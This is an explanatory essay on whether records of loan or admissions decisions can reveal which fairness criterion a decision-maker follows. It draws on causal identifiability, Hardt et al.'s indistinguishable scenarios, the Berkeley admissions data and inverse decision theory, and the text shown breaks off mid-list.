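# Can observed decisions reveal which fairness criterion a decision-maker is following?

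## The criteria, and one set of loan decisions that fits several of them

A fairness criterion is a formal condition on how decisions may differ between groups, such as men and women or people of different races. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed dozens of them for lending, bail, hiring, university admissions and other settings where someone must accept some people and reject others. People mostly use them to test decisions for discrimination or to build decision systems that pass those tests.

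An observer with records of a lender's past decisions can also try to work backwards to the criterion, if any, that the lender was following. An auditor reviewing a bank's loans might do this, as might an engineer who wants a machine-learning system to learn a standard of fairness from past human decisions instead of a written rule. Calculating the rates and checking which criterion they fit is not enough, and an example with two hundred loan applicants shows why.

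### What each criterion requires

The formulas use three variables. The protected attribute, A, is the group membership across which the observer judges fairness. The outcome, Y, is what the lender tries to predict, and Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay the loan and so counts as qualified. The lender's decision is D, and D = 1 means that it accepts the applicant. Applicants belong to Group A or Group B, written a and b in the formulas to distinguish them from the attribute A.

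Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

This formula does not include repayment, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to it largely for that reason. A lender could choose carefully in Group A and carelessly in Group B and still pass, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Worse, if the groups differ in their base rates (the share of each group that is qualified), a lender with perfect foresight who accepted exactly the people who would repay would fail.

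Hardt and colleagues' own proposals bring the outcome in. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, where the true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the lender accepts:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

This leaves the lender free to treat future defaulters however it likes. Equalized odds closes that gap by also requiring equal false positive rates, the false positive rate being the share of unqualified people whom the lender accepts:

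P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The lender with perfect foresight passes both.

Predictive parity turns the condition round. It starts from the people the lender accepted and requires that the same share of them be qualified in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Calibration within groups is the corresponding condition for scores. Many lenders first give each applicant a score, S, and then accept everyone above some cut-off. Calibration requires that people with the same score have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group:

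P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

A stricter version also requires this chance to equal s. Papers use the names of these criteria differently. Calibration is also called "sufficiency", but Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, use that word for a condition on decisions, which requires the share of qualified people to be equal across groups among the accepted and also among the rejected. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, use "calibration" for a formula that most others would call predictive parity.

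Even if two criteria produce the same rates, knowing which one a lender follows would tell an observer something about what the lender believes it owes, and to whom. Baumann and colleagues trace each criterion to a view about who has a claim to the benefit. Demographic parity gives every applicant the same claim to a loan, while equal opportunity limits the claim to people who would repay and assumes that a loan is worth the same to each of them.

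Counterfactual fairness is a different kind of condition, because it concerns one person at a time. A decision is counterfactually fair if that person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, state it with the help of a causal model, which is a description of which variables influence which, and how. Let X be everything else in the applicant's file, and let D(A←b) be the decision that the applicant would have received with the attribute set to b. For someone in Group A the condition is:

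P(D(A←a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(A←b) = d | X = x, A = a), for either decision d

Both sides describe the same applicant with the same file. To compute the right-hand side, one infers the applicant's unrecorded background traits from the file, switches the attribute in the model, and recomputes everything the attribute influences, including the decision. A matching condition covers people in Group B.

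Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges extra for red cars doesn't use race in setting its prices, yet it charges some members of that group more than it would have if they had belonged to another group.

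### Two hundred applicants

The lender has 100 applicants from each group and knows each applicant's chance of repaying. It accepts the 50 in each group who are most likely to repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50 people with a 0.9 chance of repaying | 50 people with a 0.6 chance |
| Rejected | 50 people with a 0.3 chance | 50 people with a 0.2 chance |
| Qualified people | 45 + 15 = 60 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
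| Acceptance rate | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 45/60 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 5/40 = 12.5% | 20/60 = 33% |
| Share of accepted people who repay | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |

The table treats chances as exact proportions, so that of 50 people with a 0.9 chance of repaying, exactly 45 repay. Hardt and colleagues make the same simplification because two groups, two outcomes and two decisions give only eight proportions, which a large sample can estimate closely. The table also includes information that real loan records cannot provide, namely how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

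Even with that help, the result is mixed. The decisions meet demographic parity and equal opportunity but fail equalized odds, because the lender accepts a third of Group B's unqualified applicants and an eighth of Group A's. They also fail predictive parity, by thirty percentage points. Calibration is not a useful test here. If the lender's score is the true chance of repaying, the scores automatically meet the strict version of calibration, and they would still meet it if the lender had accepted the worse half of each group.

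### Satisfying a criterion and following it

Decisions satisfy a criterion if they meet its formula. A decision-maker follows the criterion if its decisions would keep meeting the formula when circumstances change, such as when different people apply or defaults become more expensive. The table gives direct evidence only of which criteria the decisions satisfy, but the observer wants to know which one the decision-maker follows.

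Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, drew a similar distinction between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that a rule guides. He imagined Danish boys learning English at two schools, one using an old Latin-style grammar and the other a modern one. The same sentences are correct under both grammars, so the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. For Quine, a rule guides a boy only if he knows it and can state it, whereas a lender can follow a criterion in the sense defined above without ever having put it into words. But Quine also held that any talk of unspoken guidance must connect with how someone is disposed to behave in observable circumstances, and this definition of following meets that requirement.

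Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, shows that whatever a person does conforms to infinitely many rules of the form "do this if C", because C can be anything that happens to be true at the time. People who sweat when hot conform to the rule "sweat when hot", but nobody would say that they are following it. Someone can also follow a rule and fail to conform to it, as when a person following the rule of taking a pill every six hours takes one every five because their watch runs fast. Similarly, a bank could be trying to equalize its acceptance rates and fail because a branch keeps entering incomes wrongly.

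The lending case is in one respect more hopeful than Quine's, because fairness criteria require different decisions for some populations. Quine's two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so listening to the boys talk for longer would not help. A closer comparison is Saul Kripke's example, discussed by Yamada, of an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If somebody has only ever added small numbers, their record fits both operations. Similarly, the decisions about the two hundred applicants fit several fairness criteria that would require different decisions for some other populations.

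### Three lenders who would all decide this way

The first lender, the cut-off lender, has no fairness criterion. It considers a default as bad as a repaid loan is good, so it accepts only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 0.5. These are the applicants with a 0.9 chance in Group A and those with a 0.6 chance in Group B, which matches the decisions in the table.

The next lender follows demographic parity. It values repayment and default as the previous lender does, but it chooses the best policy among those with equal acceptance rates in both groups. Suppose a repaid loan scores +0.5 and a default scores −0.5, so that accepting someone with repayment chance p is worth p − 0.5 on average. If the lender raised its acceptance rate from 50% to 60% in both groups, it would accept ten more people with a repayment chance of 0.3 and ten more with a chance of 0.2, and lose 2 + 3 = 5 points.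 If it cut the rate to 40%, it would turn away ten people at 0.9 and ten at 0.6, and lose 4 + 1 = 5 points. It therefore stays at 50% and accepts the same hundred people.

A quicker argument gives the same result and also covers the lender that follows equal opportunity. All of these lenders score policies the same way, and the cut-off lender has chosen the policy with the highest score. That policy happens to have equal acceptance rates and equal true positive rates, so it is still the best choice for a lender that requires either kind of equality.

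The argument assumes that the two constrained lenders want loans to be repaid as well as parity. A lender who wanted only demographic parity could accept 10% of each group, or choose applicants at random. A fairness criterion rarely determines a set of decisions without assumptions about the decision-maker's other goals.

Whether the two lenders make the same decisions depends on the loss parameter c, the relative cost that a lender puts on accepting an unqualified person. A lender with no other concern accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is at least c, which is 0.5 in the example. If defaults become more expensive and c rises to 0.7, the cut-off lender refuses everybody in Group B. The lender following demographic parity makes the same decisions as before, because it must accept the same share of each group, and a 0.9 applicant paired with a 0.6 applicant averages 0.75, which is still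 above c. The cut-off lender produces the table for any c above 0.3 and up to 0.6, and the demographic-parity lender for any c between 0.25 and 0.75. A change in the cost of default could therefore reveal the cut-off lender even if the applicants stayed the same.

Decisions about these applicants would not separate demographic parity from equal opportunity at any acceptance rate, as long as the lender takes the best applicants first. Every chance in Group B is two-thirds of its counterpart in Group A (0.6 against 0.9, 0.2 against 0.3), and so is the base rate (40 against 60), so equal acceptance rates produce equal true positive rates. For instance, if the lender accepts 60% of each group, the true positive rates are 48/60 in Group A and 32/40 in Group B, both 80%. Distinguishing a lender following one criterion from a lender following the other would require applicants with a different spread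 of chances.

The decisions in the table rule out some criteria. A lender that knew each applicant's chance of repaying and followed equalized odds would not have produced false positive rates of 12.5% and 33%. Predictive parity would have required even stranger decisions. Group B's best applicants repay only 60% of the time, so a lender that kept accepting them would have to lower the repayment rate among Group A's accepted applicants to match, by accepting one person with a 0.3 chance of repaying for every person with a 0.9 chance. The lender was almost certain to violate at least one of these two criteria, because a lender that makes some errors cannot satisfy both when base rates differ, except in special cases.

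### Why counterfactual fairness stays open

We cannot tell from the table whether these decisions are counterfactually fair, because it does not record why the groups differ. Two invented histories illustrate this.

In one, each group contains the same mix of people, half of them steady earners and half not, but employers underpay everyone in Group B, which cuts each person's chance of repaying by a third. A Group B applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying would have had a 0.9 chance in Group A, and one with a 0.2 chance would have had a 0.3 chance. The lender accepts applicants at 0.9 and 0.6 and rejects those at 0.3 and 0.2, so nobody's decision depends on their group, and the lender's decisions are counterfactually fair.

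In the other history, half of all people are suited to office work and half to manual work, and employers steer Group A into offices and Group B into manual jobs. People suited to office work have a 0.9 chance of repaying in Group A and 0.2 in Group B. People suited to manual work have a 0.3 chance in Group A and 0.6 in Group B. The numbers in the table are the same as before, but each of the two hundred applicants would now have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group.

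Checking the rates would not distinguish these histories. The general difficulty, as Anthis and Veitch note, is that nobody observes counterfactuals directly. They show that under certain assumptions a group criterion can stand in for counterfactual fairness, but which criterion depends on the causal structure. If group membership distorts only how the outcome gets recorded, the criterion is demographic parity; if group membership affects who enters the data, the criterion may be equalized odds or calibration. They add that the counterfactual itself can be vague. For a Black defendant, it could be a world where he was born to White parents or one where his own parents were White, and it is unclear whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood.

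### What it would take to identify the criterion

Economists call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Lewbel (2018) gives essentially this definition in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses, and stresses that identification always rests on some model, even in a pure experiment. The observer of the loan table could not identify the lender's criterion even with two million applicants of the same four kinds instead of two hundred.

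The standard way to show that something is not identifiable is to give two different explanations that imply the same data. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call such explanations observationally equivalent. For this population, the cut-off lender, the demographic-parity lender and the equal-opportunity lender are observationally equivalent, so the criterion is not identifiable from the table. Under Dufour and Hsiao's definition, a feature of the explanation is still identifiable if all the equivalent explanations agree on it. None of these three lenders follows equalized odds, so if they are the only candidates left, we can tell from the table that the lender does not follow equalized odds.

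Economists encountered this problem early. Lewbel recounts how Philip Wright realized in 1915 that a supposed demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, showed supply instead, because demand had been shifting. Interpreting the data correctly required knowing whether supply or demand had shifted.

Writers disagree about whether decisions can reveal a fairness criterion, largely because they allow the observer different assumptions. Some say they cannot, because Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that call for quite different judgements of fairness but produce identical statistics, so no test on those statistics could tell them apart. Others say they can if the observer may assume that a lender is seeking the best result by a standard whose form is known. The lender's choices can then reveal the costs or weights in that standard. Still others hold that the decisions come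 from other aims, such as profit or accuracy, and that a lender can match a fairness formula without following any fairness criterion, as the cut-off lender does.

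## The case that decision records alone cannot reveal the criterion

Records of decisions show how often events occurred, but different causes can produce the same frequencies. Hardt and colleagues constructed two lending scenarios whose records match, even on which rejected applicants would have repaid. Yet the lender judges people partly by their group in one scenario and only by their wealth in the other.

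The paper calls a test "oblivious" if it needs only the outcome, the protected attribute and the lender's score or decision. Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration are all oblivious, so none of them can tell the two lenders apart.

### Two scenarios with the same records

In the profiling scenario (Scenario I in the paper), the lender knows each applicant's home language and financial record. Home language indicates a person's group and otherwise has nothing to do with repayment. The financial record reflects whether the person will repay, and it differs between the groups only because their repayment rates differ.

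In the wealth scenario (Scenario II), the lender knows each applicant's wealth. One group is richer, but two equally wealthy people are equally likely to repay, whatever their group.

Half of the applicants belong to each group. Hardt and colleagues write groups and outcomes as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so here Y = −1 means a default. The profiling scenario works like this:

- Repayment depends on the group: P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay)). About 88% of Group +1 would repay, and about 12% of Group −1.
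- Home language matches the group exactly: X₁ = A.
- The financial record is the outcome plus random noise: X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The wealth scenario works like this:

- Wealth, X₃, follows a mixture of two bell curves, each with standard deviation 1. For someone in group a, the curve has its centre at a + 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), and at a − 1 otherwise.
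- Repayment depends only on wealth: P(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2xy)).

Hardt and colleagues then work out the most accurate score a lender could use in each scenario, and the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds.

| | Profiling scenario | Wealth scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | X₂ + A (record plus group) | X₃ (wealth alone) |
| Best score under equalized odds | X₂ (record alone) | X₃ − A (wealth minus group) |

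In the profiling scenario, a lender that wants accuracy has to use group membership, and one that wants equalized odds has to ignore it. These requirements are reversed in the wealth scenario. Wealth differs between the groups even among people who repay, so a lender can reach equalized odds only by taking a point off everyone in the richer group and giving a point to everyone in the poorer one. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

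Suppose two applicants in the profiling scenario have a financial record of 0.5. The one in Group +1 gets an accurate score of 1.5, which means a 95% chance of repaying, and the one in Group −1 gets −0.5, which means a 27% chance. A lender that accepts anyone above 50% accepts the first and refuses the second. In the wealth scenario, the same two lines of data describe applicants with wealth of 1.5 and −0.5, and the lender made the same decisions without looking at their groups.

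The two sets of records match because each group has the same spread of accurate scores in both scenarios. In the profiling scenario, the accurate score is A + Y + noise. Within Group +1, 88% of people have Y = 1, so their scores centre on 2, and the other 12% have scores centred on 0. Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth in Group +1 to be exactly this mixture, and they matched Group −1 in the same way.

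The score must also predict repayment equally well in both. In the wealth scenario it does so by definition, through the formula above. In the profiling scenario, Bayes' rule gives, for someone in group a with record x:

P(Y = y | A = a, X₂ = x) ∝ exp(ay) × exp(xy) = exp(y(a + x))

Here exp(ay) comes from the group's base rate and exp(xy) from the bell curve around y. The chance of repaying depends only on the sum a + x, which is the accurate score. At a score of s, that chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−2s)), as in the wealth scenario. The equalized-odds score also matches, because it is the accurate score minus A in both scenarios.

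Many lenders never use group membership to compute scores. Such a lender would produce the equalized-odds score in the profiling scenario and the most accurate score in the wealth scenario. An observer who finds that a score satisfies equalized odds therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the lender ignores groups or carefully adjusts for them.

Seeing the applicants' files as well would not help much. Hardt and colleagues imagine an observer who sees all three features, in data where X₃ always equals X₁ + X₂. A lender that uses wealth and a lender that adds the group to the financial record would then make the same decision about every applicant. The observer would need to know what the columns mean and what causes what to tell the lenders apart, and the data don't include that information.

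### Is the match a fluke?

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) turns the two scenarios into a theorem. It uses the term "resolving" for variables that we decide may legitimately carry a group's influence into a decision. Wealth might be one. A score shows unresolved discrimination if the protected attribute influences it along some path that no resolving variable blocks. The theorem states that no criterion computed from the attribute, outcome, features and score can in general determine whether the most accurate score shows unresolved discrimination, or whether the best equalized-odds score does.

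Kilbertus and colleagues also point out a weakness: the two scenarios have different causal structures, so they can produce identical data only if some influences balance exactly. Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that such exact balancing doesn't happen, an assumption known as faithfulness. In the profiling scenario, the influences balance only if the lender gives the group exactly the weight it deserves as evidence. If the lender gave it half that weight, an observer would notice that applicants with a score of 0.5 had an 88% chance of repaying if they were in Group +1 and a 50% chance if they were in Group −1.

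They reply that the balance is natural in a predictor, because anyone who designs one for accuracy aims for exactly that weight. This seems right for a well-trained statistical model, and it means that a lender is hardest to catch when it profiles accurately. The reply is less convincing for a loan officer acting on a crude prejudice. The officer's scores would probably leave a trace, but the observer would still have to rule out other explanations for it.

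### The causal hierarchy theorem

A more general result shows that the scenarios are not a special case. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting questions into three layers: seeing (how often do things occur together?), doing (what would happen if we changed something?) and imagining (what would have happened to this person if something had been different?).

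They illustrate the layers with an invented drug. Doctors mostly give it to patients with a certain symptom, and only patients with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't, so the drug looks helpful. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. In this model, about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug, but no experiment could measure that figure, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

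According to the causal hierarchy theorem, data from a lower layer almost never settle everything at a higher one, because almost any causal model has a counterpart that produces the same data at the lower layer but gives different answers at the higher one. "Almost any" here means that a model chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception. Lending records belong to the layer of seeing, two layers below counterfactual fairness, which belongs to the layer of imagining.

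*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a two-variable example that is easy to adapt to lending. Suppose half of the applicants in each group have some unrecorded trait. A lender accepts people with the trait only if they belong to Group A, and people without it only if they belong to Group B. It therefore accepts 50% of each group, as would a lender that tosses a coin for every applicant. Even an experiment that assigned applicants to groups at random would find a 50% acceptance rate in both. But if each applicant had belonged to the other group, the first lender would have reversed every decision and the coin-tossing lender would have reversed none.

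Ibeling and Icard prove that no amount of data can verify a causal assumption strong enough to license inferences from experiments to counterfactuals in general, even if the observer knows the order in which the variables arise. So although a trait lender seems unlikely, an observer who simply assumes that the lender isn't one can't count on data to verify that assumption. Current work still builds on the theorem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) takes models that fit the same observations but differ under intervention, and measures how far one must go beyond observation to tell them apart.

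### Berkeley graduate admissions

The University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate programmes in the autumn of 1973. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the figures in 1975 and found that the gap largely vanished within departments. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. The six largest departments together admitted 44% of men and 30% of women, yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. The department with the most applicants admitted 82% of the women who applied and 62% of the men. A gap that disappears or reverses when one splits up the data is an example of Simpson's paradox.

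Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination. The distinction they drew also matters in law. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, note that a university could not admit people on the basis of their sex but might be allowed to consider which department they chose, even if sex had influenced the choice. They argue that statistical measures of fairness alone cannot separate the direct influence of sex from its influence through department choice, however much data one has.

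Comparing men and women within departments does separate them if nothing unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Another statistician, William Kruskal, objected at the time that the applicant's state of residence, for example, might affect both. Preparation could do the same. If the women who applied to a department were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates would suggest bias against them.

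Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, developed statistical tests for both cases. If there are no such hidden factors, the test is whether sex and admission are independent within each department. The 1975 analysis found too little evidence to reject independence. Rejecting it would have shown unfairness, but passing the test does not establish that admissions were fair, because a committee that behaved like the trait lender would also pass.

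If hidden factors may affect both department choice and admission, checking whether admission is independent of sex within each department is no longer the right test. Bhadane and colleagues instead use an inequality that Pearl derived in 1995 for a different purpose. For each department, they calculate the share of all men who both applied there and were admitted, calculate the same share for women, and keep the larger. They then do the same for people who applied there and were rejected. If sex has no direct effect on admission, these two shares cannot add up to more than 1. A larger sum would mean that some people would have applied to that department whatever their sex, and would have been admitted as one sex but rejected as the other.

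The data, which cover the six largest departments, easily satisfied the inequality. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million samples from the range of probabilities that fit the data, and none violated it. They call the question of whether Berkeley was fair "undecidable", because the data fit both causal models with a direct effect of sex and a model without one.

The application figures even suggest that the committees could not have failed this test whatever they did. The department where the sum could have been largest received applications from 32% of the women and about 12% of the men. If it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44, far below 1. Open exclusion of women would have passed because one could always suppose that the men who applied there had some hidden merit that the women lacked.

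Bhadane and colleagues also compare several causal definitions of fairness. One requires that sex is not a direct cause of admission. A weaker one requires only that admission rates would stay the same if everybody's sex were changed while their department was held fixed, which a committee like the trait lender would satisfy. Both definitions are compatible with exactly the same records of sex, department and admission, so an observer who knew that Berkeley met the weaker one could not tell from those records whether it also met the stronger one.

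Still, the records do rule out one causal criterion. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues first defined it, implies demographic parity in the Berkeley setting, with or without hidden factors, though writers disagree about how closely the two are connected in general. Berkeley's admission rates violate demographic parity, so they also violate this form of counterfactual fairness. Under this definition, the influence of sex on department choice is unfair, which is why Kusner and colleagues also offered a version that allows sex to influence decisions through some routes but not others.

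### How far the argument reaches

The Berkeley example shows that the hierarchy theorem rules out less than its slogan suggests. The theorem implies that the records leave some counterfactual questions open, but they may still answer others. A causal criterion with observable consequences can fail a test based on the records, although passing would not establish that the decision-maker follows it.

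The argument also leaves the group criteria largely untouched. Demographic parity and equalized odds are formulas about frequencies, so an observer with enough records, including outcomes, can check each of them directly. Hardt and colleagues' own scenarios are a good example. Suppose a lender considers a default as bad as a repaid loan is good, and accepts everyone with a score above zero. The distributions give these rates:

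| | Most accurate score: Group +1 / Group −1 | Equalized-odds score: Group +1 / Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 92% / 8% | 76% / 24% |
| True positive rate | 98% / 50% | 84% / 84% |
| False positive rate | 50% / 2% | 16% / 16% |

These two policies are easy to tell apart, and neither could be mistaken for demographic parity. The scenarios leave unclear only whether the lender used group membership to reach its decisions. The decisions on the two hundred applicants fit some group criteria equally well, but decisions on a different population could distinguish those criteria. More applicants from the same population would not distinguish the profiling lender from the wealth lender.

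This argument would fail under some assumptions. Ibeling and Icard mention the well-known result that observational data alone are enough to recover the whole causal model if every relationship is linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes. An observer has to bring such assumptions from outside the data, but may have good reasons for them.

Language models seem to avoid part of this problem because of how they are built. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that for a language model all three layers coincide, as long as one conditions only on the root variable, which is the text the model receives. If a bank's language model reads a loan file marked "woman", we can also infer from the distribution of its answers how it might have answered had the same file been marked "man". This covers only changes to the file itself.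 A woman who had lived as a man might have had a different job and income, and so a different file, and we cannot learn from the model's answers what that file would have contained.

The argument also assumes that the observer can only watch the lender's decisions. Someone who could also submit applications could invent one from a member of Group +1 with a financial record of 0.5 and a wealth of −1, a combination that never occurs in the scenarios' data. The profiling lender would accept this applicant and the wealth lender would not.

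Finally, the hierarchy theorem assumes nothing about the decision-maker's goals. It covers every mechanism that could turn files into decisions, including the trait lender's, which no bank would have a reason to adopt. An observer who assumes that the lender is trying to limit its losses rules out most of these mechanisms without looking at the records. But if that assumption is strong enough to settle the counterfactual questions, the records cannot confirm it.

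## The case for inference from uncertain decisions: recovering the cost of errors in each group

An observer who assumes that a lender is trying to limit its losses can work out from its decisions how it weighs one kind of mistake against another. This method is called inverse decision theory because it infers what people want from what they did, whereas decision theory works out what they should do from what they want and believe. Kalatu Davies, Richard Swartz and colleagues introduced it in the mid-2000s to study doctors who choose treatments from a few test results. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows when the method succeeds and how many decisions it needs, and applies it to fairness by letting the cost of a mistake differ between groups.

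### From the cost of errors to a cut-off

A lender can accept someone who would default or reject someone who would repay. Laidlaw and Russell give the first mistake a cost of c and the second a cost of 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. A real lender has four costs to think about, one for each combination of decision and outcome, but only two differences between them affect which policy is best:

- x = the cost of accepting an unqualified person minus the cost of rejecting one
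- y = the cost of rejecting a qualified person minus the cost of accepting one

The loss parameter is c = x / (x + y). If a default costs $800, a repaid loan earns $200 and a rejection costs nothing, then c = 800 / (800 + 200) = 0.8.

Let q be an applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the lender knows. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected loss is c(1 − q). Rejecting is a mistake with probability q, so its expected loss is (1 − c)q. Accepting is at least as good when:

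c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q
c − cq ≤ q − cq
c ≤ q

The best policy is therefore to accept everyone whose chance of repaying is at least c. An observer can use each decision to set a limit on c. If the lender accepts someone with a chance of 0.7, c is at most 0.7, and if it rejects someone with a chance of 0.62, c is at least 0.62. After many decisions, c must lie between the highest chance among the applicants rejected and the lowest among those accepted.

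### How many decisions the observer needs

That gap closes only if borderline applicants turn up. Laidlaw and Russell's main theorem makes this precise. Suppose that at least a share p_c × ε of applicants have a chance of repaying that is above c by no more than ε, and at least the same share have one that is below c by no more than ε. Then any estimate of c that fits the decisions will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of decisions, m, satisfies:

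m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

p_c measures how common borderline cases are, and it equals 1 if applicants' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An observer who wants to be 95% sure of estimating c to within 0.05 sets both δ and ε to 0.05. The bound is then log(40) / 0.05 = 73.8, so 74 decisions are enough.

The estimate can be off by more than 0.05 only if no applicant fell in the band just above c or none fell in the band just below it. Each band contains 5% of applicants, so the chance that all 74 fall outside a particular band is 0.95 to the power of 74, or about 2.2%. The chance that at least one of the two bands is empty is therefore below 5%.

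Estimating c to within 0.01 would take 369 decisions. If borderline applicants were ten times rarer, estimating it to within 0.05 would take 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

If every case is clear-cut, no amount of data will reveal c. A lender with perfect foresight accepts exactly the people who will repay, whether its c is 0.1 or 0.9. Similarly, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, however much they feared an outbreak. But people might disagree about a traveller who has symptoms and no test result, and their decisions would show how they weigh public health against freedom of movement. Laidlaw and Russell prove that when every case is clear-cut, any method of estimating c will, for some value of c, be badly wrong at least half the time, however many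 decisions it uses. This goes against the usual expectation that uncertainty makes people's preferences harder to infer.

### A separate estimate for each group

A lender might regard a default as worse in one group than in the other. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a doctor who weighs errors differently for patients with and without insurance. A lender that minimizes its total loss also minimizes the loss within each group, so the observer can split the records by group and estimate c in each. To be 95% sure of both estimates, the observer can allow each a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the number of decisions needed from 74 to 88 per group. At that precision, the two estimates must differ by more than 0.1 before the observer can conclude that the lender weighs errors differently.

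Laidlaw and Russell connect these estimates to calibration within groups. Calibration is a property of scores, so they count decisions as calibrated if some calibrated score, with a single cut-off for everyone, would reproduce them. According to their Lemma 5.2, decisions always meet this definition when the loss parameters are equal across groups, because the lender is then applying one cut-off to the chance of repaying, which is itself a calibrated score.

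The lemma also includes a converse, that unequal parameters rule out calibration, but this doesn't follow from the paper's definition. A counterexample is a score equal to each applicant's chance of repaying, plus 1 if the lender accepted them. Everyone with a score of 1.6 has a 0.6 chance of repaying, whatever their group, so the score is as informative as the chance itself. A cut-off of 1 on this score reproduces the decisions even if the lender used very different cut-offs in the two groups. The attempted proof compares the repayment rates of everyone accepted in each group, but those rates also depend on how many applicants are far above the cut-off, a problem known as infra-marginality. Unequal parameters rule out only a common cut-off on the chance of repaying.

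The two hundred loan applicants are a poor test because none of them is borderline. In Group A the lender accepted people with a 0.9 chance of repaying and rejected people with a 0.3 chance, so c lies between 0.3 and 0.9. In Group B it accepted people at 0.6 and rejected people at 0.2, so c lies between 0.2 and 0.6. c could be 0.5 in both groups, or it could be 0.8 in Group A and 0.3 in Group B. More applicants of the same four kinds would not help, but a single Group A applicant with a 0.6 chance would. If the lender rejected this person, it would be turning down someone as likely to repay as the people it accepted in Group B.

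### Lenders that ignore part of the file

Few decision-makers use all the information they have. Laidlaw and Russell describe an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the method works almost as before. The observer calculates the chance of a heart attack from those two measurements alone and looks for the chance at which the doctor starts treating. The formula for the number of decisions is the same, except that p_c now counts the cases that are borderline on the doctor's limited information.

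An observer who doesn't know what the doctor ignores may be unable to recover c. In one of Laidlaw and Russell's examples, every case has two features, which are either both positive or both negative. One decision-maker looks only at the first feature and has a c of 0.4, and another looks only at the second and has a c of 0.6. The chance that Y = 1 is about 0.4 when the first feature is close to zero, and about 0.6 when the second is. Both decision-makers therefore accept exactly the cases with positive features.

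To exclude such coincidences, Laidlaw and Russell add a condition they call MD-smoothness, where MD stands for "minimum disagreement". For each other set of information that the decision-maker might be using, the minimum disagreement is how often the actual decisions differ from those of the closest rule based on that information. The condition requires that this disagreement not jump when c changes slightly. In the example it jumps, because it is zero when c is exactly 0.4 and positive at nearby values.

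When the condition holds, the observer can recover c without knowing in advance what the decision-maker ignores, but needs more data. The number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so doubling the precision can take four times as many decisions. That number grows only slowly with the number of items in the file, as long as the decision-maker relies on a few of them.

### What unequal cut-offs leave open

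Suppose there are many borderline applicants and the observer finds that a lender uses different cut-offs in the two groups. The difference could still have several explanations, as another invented population shows.

The two groups are equally large and have the same spread of incomes. The chance of repaying rises with income, and its average across both groups runs evenly from 0.1 at the lowest income to 0.9 at the highest. At every income, people in Group A have a chance 0.1 above this average and people in Group B have one 0.1 below it. Chances therefore run evenly from 0.2 to 1 in Group A and from 0 to 0.8 in Group B. The lender accepts everyone from 0.6 upwards in Group A and from 0.4 upwards in Group B. At least three kinds of lender would do this:

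- A lender with no fairness criterion that sets c at 0.6 for Group A and 0.4 for Group B.
- A lender that follows demographic parity and has a c of 0.5 for everyone. It accepts the top half of each group. If it accepted slightly more people, it would add equal numbers at 0.6 and 0.4, who average 0.5, so it would gain nothing.
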